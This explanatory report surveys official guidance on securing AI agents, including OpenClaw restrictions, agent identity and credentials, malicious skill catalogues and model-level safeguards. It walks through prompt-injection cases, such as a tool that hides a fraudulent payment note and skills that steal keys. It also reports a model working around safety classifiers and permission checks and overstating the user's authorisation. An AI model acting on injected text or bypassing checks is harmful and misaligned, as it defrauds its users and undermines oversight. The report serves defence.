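On the most charitable reading, low-risk work is only the first stage. The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation first permits an agent a narrow set of actions, perhaps in a sandbox. The organisation then widens the agent's access and autonomy as evaluations go well, and narrows them again after failures. In their conclusion, the agencies advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and the word "beginning" suggests that other tasks may follow. In its May post in New Business, the NCSC similarly advises building confidence through tightly bounded pilots before expanding the scope.

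The text only partly supports this reading. It clearly allows an agent's access and autonomy to grow, but both can grow without the agent taking on riskier work. For example, a company could let an agent sort supplier catalogues unsupervised overnight, and the catalogues would be no more sensitive than before.

The agencies want controls to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". The word "autonomously" may imply that people could deliberately move an agent to higher-risk work. However, the agencies set no time limit on the low-risk rule and never say when it would stop applying, what evidence would justify an exception or who should decide.

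The phased reading probably fits the document best as a whole, but an organisation that relies on it is assuming a permission that the agencies never give. A water company that followed the document's introduction would keep agents away from its pumps indefinitely, while one that followed its deployment advice might connect an agent after a successful trial.

The NCSC's May summary shortens the rule to "use agents only for low-risk tasks", omitting "non-sensitive". It also says an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. That test depends more on the organisation than on the task, so the same agent could be ready for deployment at one organisation but not at another that has no staff able to monitor it.

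### Choosing autonomy before safeguards

Neither Turner nor Mascellino reports a ceiling on tasks in the NCSC interim advice of August. Turner describes a procedure for matching safeguards to the work, which has roughly four steps:

1. **Decide how much autonomy the agent needs.** Some agents only make suggestions or do tightly constrained, low-risk tasks. Others can change systems in live use and make decisions with little or no human intervention.
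2. **Set the level of risk the organisation will accept.** More autonomy means more potential damage if the agent malfunctions, sees information it shouldn't or goes beyond its task.
3. **Write down what the agent may and may not do.** This includes "red lines" that it must never cross. The organisation should consider the agent's instructions and everything it can reach, directly or indirectly.
4. **Choose the safeguards.** The protections built into a model are a baseline. If a failure would cost more than the organisation can accept, it should add others, such as classifiers, which are programs that sort text or actions into acceptable and unacceptable.

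Many products arrive with a lot of autonomy already switched on, so a buyer who chooses the product first may never decide how much freedom the agent should have. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) argues in *Case Study: Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) that accepting the risks of broader capabilities should be "an intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked default settings.

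The NCSC wants red lines written down partly because an agent "does not have common sense or human traits". Someone has to think of and write down even the rules that few managers would need to give a new clerk, such as not deleting complaints about the manager. In that example, it is better to remove the agent's permission to delete as well.

An agent's autonomy can also increase under this procedure. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people are around to supervise, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Mascellino reports that it also advises organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they will tolerate. A model update or a new tool could change that assessment.

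In May the NCSC had asked whether the job needs AI at all, a question to settle before the first step. An organisation might be able to simplify the process, drop it or automate it in a less risky way. ASD and its partners similarly suggest getting rid of low-value processes. People choosing an agent can easily overlook this question because they have usually already decided to have one.

The procedure relies heavily on the organisation's judgement, and the Five Eyes agencies warn that agents' unpredictability makes their risks hard to assess fully before deployment. A company that underestimates the risk in step two will choose weak safeguards in step four. A ceiling requires less judgement, although someone still has to decide what counts as low-risk. But the procedure is more useful to organisations that already run agents with a lot of freedom, because it helps them choose safeguards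 instead of only ruling out what they are doing.

Singapore combines the two approaches. IMDA recommends "graduated autonomy", in which agents fully automate low-risk activities but need human oversight or approval for high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also advises against using OpenClaw's open-source version in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data. IMDA says those environments require enterprise-grade systems with built-in controls on identity, policy and data. An agent can therefore be given riskier tasks if its developer has secured it better. The Five Eyes agencies could have resolved much of the tension in their own document by doing the same.

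### National responses to OpenClaw

OpenClaw launched in November 2025 and spread quickly, particularly in China. By default, the agent has the same access as the user account that installed it. It may accept instructions from anyone in a shared chat channel. IMDA notes that a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical.

Many reports describe China as having banned OpenClaw, but the restrictions were narrower and less uniform than that. The main account is a Bloomberg story, which appeared as The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) and relies on unnamed people familiar with the notices. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The notices differed:

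- Some banned certain employees, including staff at state-run banks and some government agencies, from installing it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network.
- Others required only prior approval.
- Several told recipients to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal.

One person said a ban also covered the families of military personnel. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026).

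The official text China published is milder. On 11 March 2026, the vulnerability platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), contains recommendations but no general ban. For offices, the platform advises prohibiting unapproved OpenClaw terminals on internal networks, running the agent on a separate network segment and keeping complete logs. It lists Party and government bodies among the users who can combine OpenClaw with security tools, which suggests that at least some of them are allowed to run it.

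The same text covers automated financial trading, for which the platform recommends human review, a second confirmation for key operations and an emergency mechanism to halt trading. Trading is unlikely to count as low-risk under the guidance from ASD and its partners, and IMDA tells individuals to avoid using the open-source version for financial transactions. Chinese officials also disagreed about whether to curb the use of OpenClaw. While agencies and banks were receiving the notices, local governments in cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering multimillion-yuan subsidies to start-ups that built on it.

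On 22 March China's national computer emergency response centre and the Cyber Security Association of China published further guidance on OpenClaw. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reports that it addressed individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. Such a wide audience casts doubt on the claim that China had banned the software.

On 16 March, Hong Kong's technology secretary said he had asked government departments not to install OpenClaw (The Star, *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw*, 2026). The restriction applied "at this stage" to computers connected to government networks, according to GMT8 Press' *OpenClaw will not be installed on computers connected to government networks* (2026). The Standard reported that the city's Digital Policy Office recommended precautions for other organisations and individuals,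 such as strict isolation and better management of credentials.

Taiwan's ACS didn't restrict the product. It published five safeguards, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sets out in its March report:

1. **Isolate the agent.** Install it on a new or freshly formatted computer, or in a virtual machine or container, and not on a computer used for daily work or for storing secrets.
2. **Give it temporary access.** Register separate email and social media accounts for it. If it must log in to outside services, use credentials that expire automatically.
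3. **Set up a human "brake".** Require a person to confirm each high-risk operation, such as sending email or running system commands.
4. **Write safety rules into long-term memory.** Put important restrictions in the agent's core memory file, and review and back up its memory regularly.
5. **Check skill packages.** Scan the description and code of any add-on before installing it, and stop and report it if it asks to download unknown files or connect to unknown sites.

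None of the five excludes any kind of task, but the ministry's own example is cautious. It interviewed a user who ran OpenClaw in a cloud virtual machine and gave it only non-sensitive jobs, such as calendar entries, household shopping and price comparisons. Taiwan's digital minister told legislators that the ministry would watch how the technology developed before deciding whether to bring it into government systems, the Taipei Times reported.

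| Issuer | Whom it addressed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, reported notices | Government agencies and state-owned enterprises | A ban for some staff, prior approval for others |
| Mainland China, ministry platform | Companies, individuals, Party and government bodies | No unapproved use on internal networks; controls elsewhere |
| Hong Kong's technology secretary | Government departments | No installation on computers connected to government networks |
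| Taiwan's ACS | Organisations and the public | Five safeguards |
| Singapore's IMDA and Cyber Security Agency | Organisations and individuals | No open-source version near sensitive data or mission-critical systems |
| Western Australia's security operations centre | Administrators | Follow the vendor's instructions to fix critical flaws |

The Western Australian notice, WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), treats OpenClaw like any other software with a serious flaw. ACS disagrees, arguing in its press release *小心AI代理變資安破口 資安署提醒導入OpenClaw應落實五項資安防護* (2026) that the danger of agents comes from their architecture rather than any single vulnerability. The release also describes a flaw that let a malicious web page gain administrator rights over the agent by guessing, and says a patch came out in January.

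If ACS is right, banning one product has limited value too. A ban is quick to issue and compliance is fairly easy to check, which helps when software spreads faster than anyone can assess it. But OpenClaw had already changed its name twice by March, and Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax had released their own versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) names two more, NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw, and tells organisations to verify whether such variants meet their security requirements. A ban on the name alone would miss these, although some of the Chinese notices reportedly covered "related apps".

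### A town council's incoming mail

Suppose a town council wants an agent to read its incoming email and forward each message to the right department. Most messages are about missed bin collections or planning applications. Some ask for housing help and mention an illness, and occasionally one reports that a child is in danger.

Under the limit set by the Five Eyes guidance, the council should keep the agent out of its main inbox. The sorting is repetitive and well defined, but the messages are often sensitive, and misplacing a report about a child could do serious harm. The council could perhaps start with a mailbox for missed bins, though even those messages may contain sensitive details, such as a disability that prevents a resident from moving the bin. If the guidance is read as allowing expansion in phases, the council could add planning objections later, but the guidance doesn't specify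 whether the agent may ever read the housing requests.

The NCSC's approach could allow an agent to work on the council's main inbox. Its interim advice is meant for public bodies as well as companies, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*. The council should first ask whether it needs an agent. A web form where residents choose a subject would sort much of the mail without AI. For the rest, the agent might only suggest a department for a clerk to confirm. The council could accept a bin complaint sitting in the wrong queue for a day, but not a report about a child, so staff would need another way to catch urgent messages. Its red lines might be that the agent never deletes mail, answers residents or forwards anything outside the council. The IT department could enforce these by withholding the permissions.

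The responses to OpenClaw matter only if the council's agent runs on OpenClaw or a closely related product. The restrictions would not apply to an unrelated product with the same access to the same inbox. A Hong Kong government department couldn't install OpenClaw on a networked computer, even to sort bin complaints. Whether a Chinese agency could use it would depend on which notice the agency had received. Singapore's advice would rule out the open-source version because the inbox contains sensitive mail. Taiwan's safeguards would require a person to confirm every email the agent sent. If the agent forwarded messages, a clerk's approvals would use up much of the time the council hoped to save. Moving messages between folders instead might avoid the problem.

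The answers differ most over the housing requests. The Five Eyes rule bars the agent from handling them because they are sensitive, while the NCSC's procedure lets the council decide how much risk is acceptable. Much of that risk falls on the residents who made the requests, and neither Turner nor Mascellino mentions any advice to consult the people whose data an agent will read.

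## Identities, permissions and third-party tools

The agencies largely agree that each agent should have its own identity, as little access as possible and credentials that soon expire. A small organisation can follow much of this advice with ordinary account settings. The advice on third-party tools is harder to follow because scanners miss many malicious tools.

### How an agent gets access

Suppose a company's agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. After the model outputs its request, access works in four steps:

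1. **Identity.** The finance system has an account for the agent, under a name such as "procurement-agent".
2. **Credential.** The harness sends the request with a credential, which shows that it comes from that account. The credential may be a password, an API key or a token, which is a digital pass that a system issued earlier.
3. **Rule.** The finance system checks whether that account may make this payment.
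4. **Action.** If the rule allows it, the system makes the payment and logs it under the agent's name.

The finance system has no information about why the agent requested the payment, so an attacker can take money by stealing the credential or by getting the agent to make the request.

Many organisations take shortcuts with the first three steps. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards institute, describes people letting agents log in with their users' passwords. If an employee does this and the agent makes a payment, the log records the payment as the employee's, so an auditor cannot tell whether a person or an agent was responsible. The company also can't shut the agent out without locking out the employee.

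Long-lived credentials cause a different problem. Many API keys and tokens work for anyone who presents them, and NIST says people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, logs and notes. Someone who finds a key in a log a week later can't use it if it expired after ten minutes, but a key with no expiry date will still work unless somebody has cancelled it.

If the finance system checks the rule only at start-up, an agent approved that morning could still pay a supplier the company dropped at noon.

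Installing an agent on an employee's own computer can combine several of these mistakes. The agent runs under the employee's account, so it can open whatever the employee can and act in the employee's name. It also tends to use permanent keys stored in local files. NIST accepts that people will keep running agents this way because it is convenient, and suggests sandboxing these agents.

### The procurement agent

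ASD and its partners describe an organisation that uses a procurement agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To save time, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over one of the procurement agent's low-risk tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without triggering any alerts.

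The tool might do nothing more than convert currencies. It has no account in the finance system, so the attacker can't use it to request a payment directly. But it can hide instructions in the text it returns to the model. The attack could go like this:

1. The agent asks the tool to convert an invoice from euros to pounds.
2. The tool returns the right amount, plus a note that the supplier has a new bank account and needs the money today.
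3. The model treats the note as part of its task, and outputs requests to change the contract and pay the invoice.
4. The harness attaches the agent's credential to both requests.
5. The finance system finds a valid credential and a permission to approve payments, so it pays the attacker.

The agent has become a confused deputy. The attacker didn't need to steal a password, and every check worked as designed. The payment appears in the log as an ordinary one made by the procurement agent, so staff may take a long time to notice the attack.

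The table below applies the agencies' controls to this agent one after another. The amounts and times are only examples.

| Control added | Access before | Access after |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Every contract, payment and mailbox | Read-only access to office supply contracts, payments up to £1,000, one mailbox |
| Separate roles | One agent reads suppliers' messages and makes payments | That agent only drafts payments, and a second agent with no outside tools makes them |
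| Just-in-time credentials | Payments at any hour | Payments for ten minutes, for one invoice |
| Check on every request | Payments to any bank account, on the strength of the start-up approval | Payments only to the account now on an approved supplier's record |
| Proxy that holds the key | The paying agent can read and copy the payment key | The paying agent can use the key through the proxy but can't see it |

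With all five controls, the attacker might still get the company to pay a real supplier too early or too much, up to £1,000. That is a much smaller loss, and the company can probably recover it.

Least privilege provides most of the protection here. Checking every request adds little unless the rule covers details such as the bank account, or the agent's permissions have changed since start-up.

But least privilege is hard to apply to an agent whose work varies. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish it when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. An agent that pays invoices has fairly predictable needs, but one investigating why sales fell last month might need almost any file in the company.

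ASD and its partners suggest granting extra access for each subtask and withdrawing it as soon as the subtask ends. If the model decides what access each subtask requires, a hidden instruction can make it request more. The agencies partly address this risk by recommending that agents never change their own privileges.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence that limited permissions can stop a capable agent. The security vendor Token Security says the agent obtained valid keys to Hugging Face's cloud systems but couldn't use them to change anything. It also says a database rejected the agent's credentials because they came from an unapproved source. Token Security has an interest in telling the story this way, but both details fit the agencies' advice. The database's rule is a useful addition to the third step because it means a working password isn't enough by itself.

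### How the agencies' controls compare

The Five Eyes agencies ask for the most technical measures, and Taiwan's ACS for the simplest. The NCSC's interim advice is in between.

| Control | Five Eyes guidance | NCSC interim advice | ACS advice | Could a small organisation do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity | Cryptographic identity with unique keys or certificates | Unique identity, distinct from people and systems | Separate accounts, including email and social media | Yes, as a separate account |
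| Register of agents | Yes, and refuse any agent not on it | Not reported | Not mentioned | A list, yes; automatic refusal, rarely |
| Short-lived access | Just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions | Shortest workable lifetime | Credentials that expire automatically | Yes, if the service offers it |
| Check on every request | Yes, through a central decision point | Not reported | Not mentioned | Only through the products it buys |
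| Secrets hidden from the agent | Not mentioned | Proxies that add the credential | Not mentioned | With technical help or a suitable product |

With a cryptographic identity, the agent's software keeps a private key and uses it to sign each message. The service checks the signature with a matching public key and never needs the private one. By contrast, a program that logs in with a password has to send it, so anyone who intercepts the password can use it again. ASD and its partners want an agent to produce a fresh proof before every privileged request, so that a copied signature can't be used for the next one.

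They also want each agent to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This check would reveal whether an attacker had replaced the agent's software. It would not have prevented the attack on the procurement agent, which was running its own code and using its own key when it followed the hidden note.

The register lists each approved agent and its role. The agencies recommend regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, which should reveal any that a department started without telling the security team. When one agent delegates work to another, the agencies want the delegated access to expire, because the sub-agent could otherwise keep it long after finishing the job. They also want the system to record who granted what access to whom.

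The NCSC's proxies, as Turner describes them, work differently by keeping credentials hidden from the agent. The agent sends its request to a proxy, a program that sits between it and the outside service, and the proxy adds the credentials before passing the request on. A hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal credentials it doesn't have. But the agent can still send a harmful request, and the proxy will add the credentials unless it also checks what the request is for.

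The NCSC's list of credentials also includes OAuth grants, the permissions that people give when they click "allow" to connect an app to an account. These are easy to forget because nobody has to type or store a password. Logged-in sessions are also easy to overlook. If an agent controls a web browser in which the finance manager is logged in to the bank, the agent can reach the bank account too.

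The agencies differ slightly on when access should expire. The main Five Eyes recommendations include just-in-time credentials only for high-impact or privileged actions, but an appendix on what organisations should do before adopting agents advises replacing all static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. In May, the NCSC had also recommended using temporary credentials where possible and revoking elevated access after each task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

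Short credential lifetimes give limited protection against a fast attacker. An agent under an attacker's control can make many requests in ten minutes, even though that is a short time for a thief who has to find a key and work out what it opens. Credentials therefore need narrow permissions as well as short lifetimes.

The NCSC wrote its interim advice for small organisations as well as large ones, according to ICAEW. Suppose a charity with five staff wants an agent to manage bookings for its hall. Without a security team, it could:

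- create a separate email account for the agent and share only the bookings calendar with it
- choose the narrowest permission on offer whenever it connects the agent to a service
- set an expiry date on each key, or a reminder to cancel the key if the service has no such option
- keep a list of the agent's accounts and keys, and go through it every month.

These steps cover all of ACS's advice on access and a fair amount of the NCSC's. The charity can't build cryptographic identities or a central decision point, but it can ask a supplier whether the product has them. The most useful question may be whether the agent can read its own keys, since a supplier should be able to answer it easily.

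An organisation also has to remove stray credentials that it never meant an agent to have. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. For the charity, this could be a former treasurer's password in an old shared document, which would let the agent log in as the treasurer despite the controls on its own account.

### How malicious tools reach an agent

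Agents often use tools that strangers wrote. Many people extend their agents with skill packages, or "skills". A skill is a folder that contains an instruction file in plain language, usually named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) explains that an agent normally sees only a short description of each skill at first and loads the full file when a task needs it. The scripts typically run with all the privileges of the person who installed the skill.

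Attackers can disguise a malicious tool by publishing it under the same name as a trusted one, or a similar name. ASD and its partners call this "squatting". It happened on a large scale in early 2026 on ClawHub, the public catalogue of skills for OpenClaw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from a single account. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, and inflated download counts and ratings so that theirs appeared above the real ones. The skills stole API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data.

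To publish a skill, the attackers needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to verify that every outside component comes from a trusted source, but no skill marketplace linked published skills to a verified identity. Before the campaign was discovered, a buyer could not have told the attackers' twelve accounts from those of honest new publishers.

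ASD and its partners say that agents that choose their own tools are more likely to pick those with persuasive descriptions. An attacker might describe a currency converter as "the most accurate and the official choice for all invoices", and the agent may select it over a better converter with a plainer description. The agencies recommend describing tools in a standard format without persuasive language. An organisation can rewrite the descriptions of tools it has approved, but not those of tools in a public catalogue that its agent searches.

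Some tools change after review. The Five Eyes agencies warn about tools and agents that load new packages while running. A skill may contain only a harmless-looking line that downloads a script from a website. The script may be harmless during the review, but an attacker could replace it a week later. Scanning the skill again would find nothing, because the skill itself has not changed.

The agencies' main defence is a list of approved tools and versions, regularly verified as secure. The agent can't use a tool that isn't on the list, so it can't pick a look-alike, and a persuasive description can only influence its choice among approved tools. The list needs to include versions because a publisher could otherwise add something harmful in an update. The list doesn't control what an approved tool downloads, so an organisation also needs to restrict the tool's network access. The agencies warn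 that an outdated or incomplete list can give agents more access than intended.

They also refer buyers to CISA's documents on software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a piece of software. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, an organisation with SBOMs can quickly look up which of its products contain it. This helps with ordinary flaws in an agent's harness and tools, but much less with a malicious skill, which may be a single text file with no listed components.

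### How common malicious skills are

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two public catalogues, which mainly serve users of coding agents such as Claude Code. They looked for malicious skills in three stages:

1. They used pattern matching and an AI model to pick out 4,287 skills with suspicious code or instructions.
2. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake keys as bait. In 762 cases they saw a warning sign, such as the skill sending the bait to an outside address.
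3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The catalogues removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. One attacker, who impersonated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1%.

The researchers found about one malicious skill in every 630, which is a lower bound. They ran each skill for no more than 60 seconds at a time, so they could have missed an attack that waited longer. When they checked a sample of 413 suspicious but unconfirmed skills, 1.9% turned out to be attacks. If the sample is typical, they missed about 80 attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample had triggers that did not activate during the test, so nobody knows what those skills would have done.

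*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* cites far higher estimates, with reports that up to 47% of the skills on ClawHub are malicious or have security issues. Much of the gap probably comes from what researchers count. A password manager has to read passwords, which looks suspicious to a scanner, and many of the skills that Liu and colleagues examined and cleared were legitimate security tools of this kind. The 47% figure also covers a different catalogue. An organisation should treat one in 630 as the minimum rate of deliberate attacks in two catalogues in January, and the higher figures as a rough measure of how many skills deserve a closer look.

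A user can't easily recognise malicious skills. One skill named "email" secretly copied every message to the attacker, and one named "math-calculator" gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in the plain-language instruction file and 8.5% were in executable code, so a traditional scanner that looks only at code would miss most of them.

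### Whether scanning works

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs rightly tells users to scan a skill's description as well as its code, but scanning protects them only if the scanner works.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested the three scanners that ClawHub uses. One relies on an LLM, one analyses code without running it, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs. Two people with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and agreed on which ones raised a concern that needed human review.

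| Scanner | Share of the people's concerns it caught | Share of its own warnings that people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 61% | 67% |
| Code analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged. Across the 61,990 skills that all three covered, at least one scanner flagged 39%, but all three flagged only 446. A user who avoids every flagged skill will lose many useful ones and still install some bad ones.

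The 180 skills tested came from a pool of only 276 that the researchers could match exactly to archived copies, so the rates may differ for ClawHub as a whole. A concern that needs review is also a much broader category than malice, so the scanners may do better against obvious malware than these figures suggest.

Even so, scanning has let malware through. In *MalSkills* (2026), researchers ran their own detector on seven catalogues and confirmed 400 malicious skills by hand. Of these, 262 were in ClawHub and two other catalogues that already claimed to have security checks.

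User reviews are not much help either. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings had no stars or comments in June 2026. The attackers in the ClawHub campaign also faked their ratings.

A small organisation should still scan skills, since a scan takes little effort and a warning is useful, but it shouldn't install a skill just because the scan finds nothing. It is safer to install very few skills and have someone read each instruction file, which is possible because the file is in plain language. The reader may still miss some malicious instructions, because some attackers hide them in invisible characters. A malicious skill that gets through has much less to steal if the agent can access only the bookings calendar and one mailbox, and is kept off staff computers, as ACS recommends.

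### Standards for agent identity

The advice on identity assumes that different companies' products can recognise an agent and enforce the limits on it. The procurement agent might use one company's email, another's finance system and a third's contract database. Each product has to accept the agent's identity, distinguish it from a person's and enforce a permission as narrow as "pay this invoice". If one offers only an all-purpose API key, the organisation has to give the agent too much access or do without that service.

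Several of the necessary standards already exist. NIST recommends building on OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. It also recommends SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs their own cryptographic identities. Another protocol, DPoP, ties a token to a key that only its rightful holder has, so someone who steals only the token can't use it. An organisation can therefore use short-lived, narrow credentials now if its suppliers support them.

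Standards for passing authority from one agent to another are less mature. Suppose the procurement agent is allowed to spend £1,000 and asks a sub-agent to buy £50 of paper. The sub-agent should be allowed to spend only £50, and the shop's system should be able to verify that limit. NIST points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry such limits along the chain of agents and reduce authority at each step.

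The Five Eyes agencies acknowledged in May that the relevant standards were immature, but recommended controls that are much easier to apply with mature standards. A large company can build the missing parts itself, while a small one has to wait for its suppliers, who may be waiting for the standards.

NIST is working on this but has not yet produced its planned practical guide. In February 2026 it included research on agent security and identity in a wider initiative on agent standards, which also supports industry-led standards and open-source protocols. The same month, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They proposed a project to build example systems from commercially available technology and write a guide on how to copy them. They also asked readers what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the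 identity should last longer than a single task, and how an agent could prove its authority to take a particular action.

The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a NIST talk given on 10 November. He still described it as a planned project. In mid-November, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had released a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, but had not yet published a draft project description.

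A second project will adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and NIST plans to cover both single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists the volume on agents last of five in the release order, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. Organisations that deploy agents before then will have to work from general identity standards and the agencies' advice.

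The NCCoE project will at first cover only agents that an organisation runs itself. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later stage. That omission matters to any organisation with a public website. If a resident gives an agent the password to a council tax account, the council may be unable to tell the agent from the resident. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give such agents their own credentials.

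## Safeguards in the model and its instructions

Model-level safeguards aim to stop an agent's model from requesting something harmful. They include the model's training, the rules people write for it, and other AI models that check what it reads or decides. Limited permissions reduce the damage the agent can do if its model makes a harmful request anyway. The best models now resist most attempts at prompt injection, but persistent attackers still get some through. Every agency that recommends model-level safeguards also recommends others that don't depend on the model.

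### Five safeguards and what they depend on

The agencies recommend five safeguards that might keep the model from following the hidden line about forwarding invoices when the office manager's agent opens the caterer's email.

In adversarial training, the developer shows the model many examples of attacks before the agent is sold, and reinforces responses that continue the user's task. ASD and its partners suggest generating artificial examples that resemble real working conditions and concentrating on inputs that leave the model most uncertain. The training helps more when new attacks resemble the examples. A company that buys a finished agent usually can't do this training itself, but it can choose a model whose developer has done so.

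A ranking of instructions sets how much authority the model should give each source. The organisation's standing rules might come first and the manager's request second, while emails and web pages count only as information. The harness labels each part, and developers can train models to respect the labels. This works only if the model ranks each piece of text correctly, even when an email contains a false claim of authority. Newer models are not always better at this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's earlier Opus 5.

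Written prohibitions are the simplest of the five. The Five Eyes agencies want clear, limited objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. According to Turner, the NCSC's interim advice is that instructions should also cover what the agent is meant to achieve and when it should stop and ask a person. A prohibition works only if it is still in the text the model receives and the model interprets it correctly and obeys it.

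A filter checks incoming text before the agent's model reads it. Many filters are small AI models that score how much a passage looks like an attack, and the harness blocks anything above a set score. A filter runs outside the agent's model, but it belongs with the model-level safeguards because it relies on an AI model to recognise attacks and fails when that model misses one.

Finally, a second model can check the agent's decisions. ASD and its partners recommend a secondary agent that compares new tasks with the organisation's policy before the first agent carries them out. If the first agent was asked to move a meeting, the second might flag an attempt to send twenty invoices to a stranger. An attacker then has to manipulate both models, but the second adds little protection if the same text works on both.

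Germany's BSI covers several of these measures in its November 2025 guide to evasion attacks. *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) lists secure system prompts (the standing instructions an organisation gives a model), content filters and user confirmation. *BSI*, a summary by the cloud company ayedo, adds that the agency's suggested baseline includes structured prompts, labels on data and minimal privileges, which don't rely on the model.

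| Safeguard | Five Eyes guidance | NCSC interim advice | BSI guide | ACS advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, for developers | Not reported | Not reported | Not mentioned |
| Ranking or labelling of text | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Written prohibitions | Yes | Yes, repeated if necessary | Yes, in system prompts | Yes, in the memory file |
| Filters | Yes | Classifiers where the risk requires them | Yes | Only scans of skill packages |
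| Second model as a check | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not mentioned |
| Stated limits | Input controls "partially mitigate" risks | Built-in safeguards and prompts are not enough | No complete solution | None stated |

### Why a written rule is not an enforced one

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer in a database, the query is an instruction and the customer's name is data. In the 1990s, attackers found that they could type database commands into the name box of a poorly written website, and the database would run them. Programmers can now prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by marking in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database never runs that part as a command.

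LLMs have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that inside an LLM "there is only ever ‘next token’". A token is a short piece of text. The harness joins the organisation's rules, the manager's request and the caterer's email into one series of tokens, and the model predicts what should come next. A rule against emailing outsiders and a hidden line about invoices therefore influence the same prediction.

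Training and labels can make the model more likely to follow the rule. It may do so nearly every time, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will. By contrast, the text of an email has no effect on whether a block on the mail server stays in place.

David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was. Organisations should therefore try to make attacks less likely and less damaging. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool. David C also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and about filters that only look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

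BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) had already called the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into other applications. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, the agency's later guide still offers "no single bullet proof solution". OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Models have become much more resistant since 2023, but agencies and developers still give the same reason for distrusting them.

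A written rule can also fail without an attacker. An agent that took a ban on emailing outsiders literally couldn't tell the caterer about the new date, while one that took it loosely might decide that anyone mentioned in the manager's calendar is an insider. In rare cases, a model also gets around its restrictions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored.

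### Safety rules in the agent's memory

ACS's memory file and the NCSC's repeated instructions both keep a safety rule in the model's context after the harness compresses older text, but neither forces the model to follow it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gives the example of an OpenClaw user writing in a file called MEMORY.md that the agent must get a person's consent before deleting emails.

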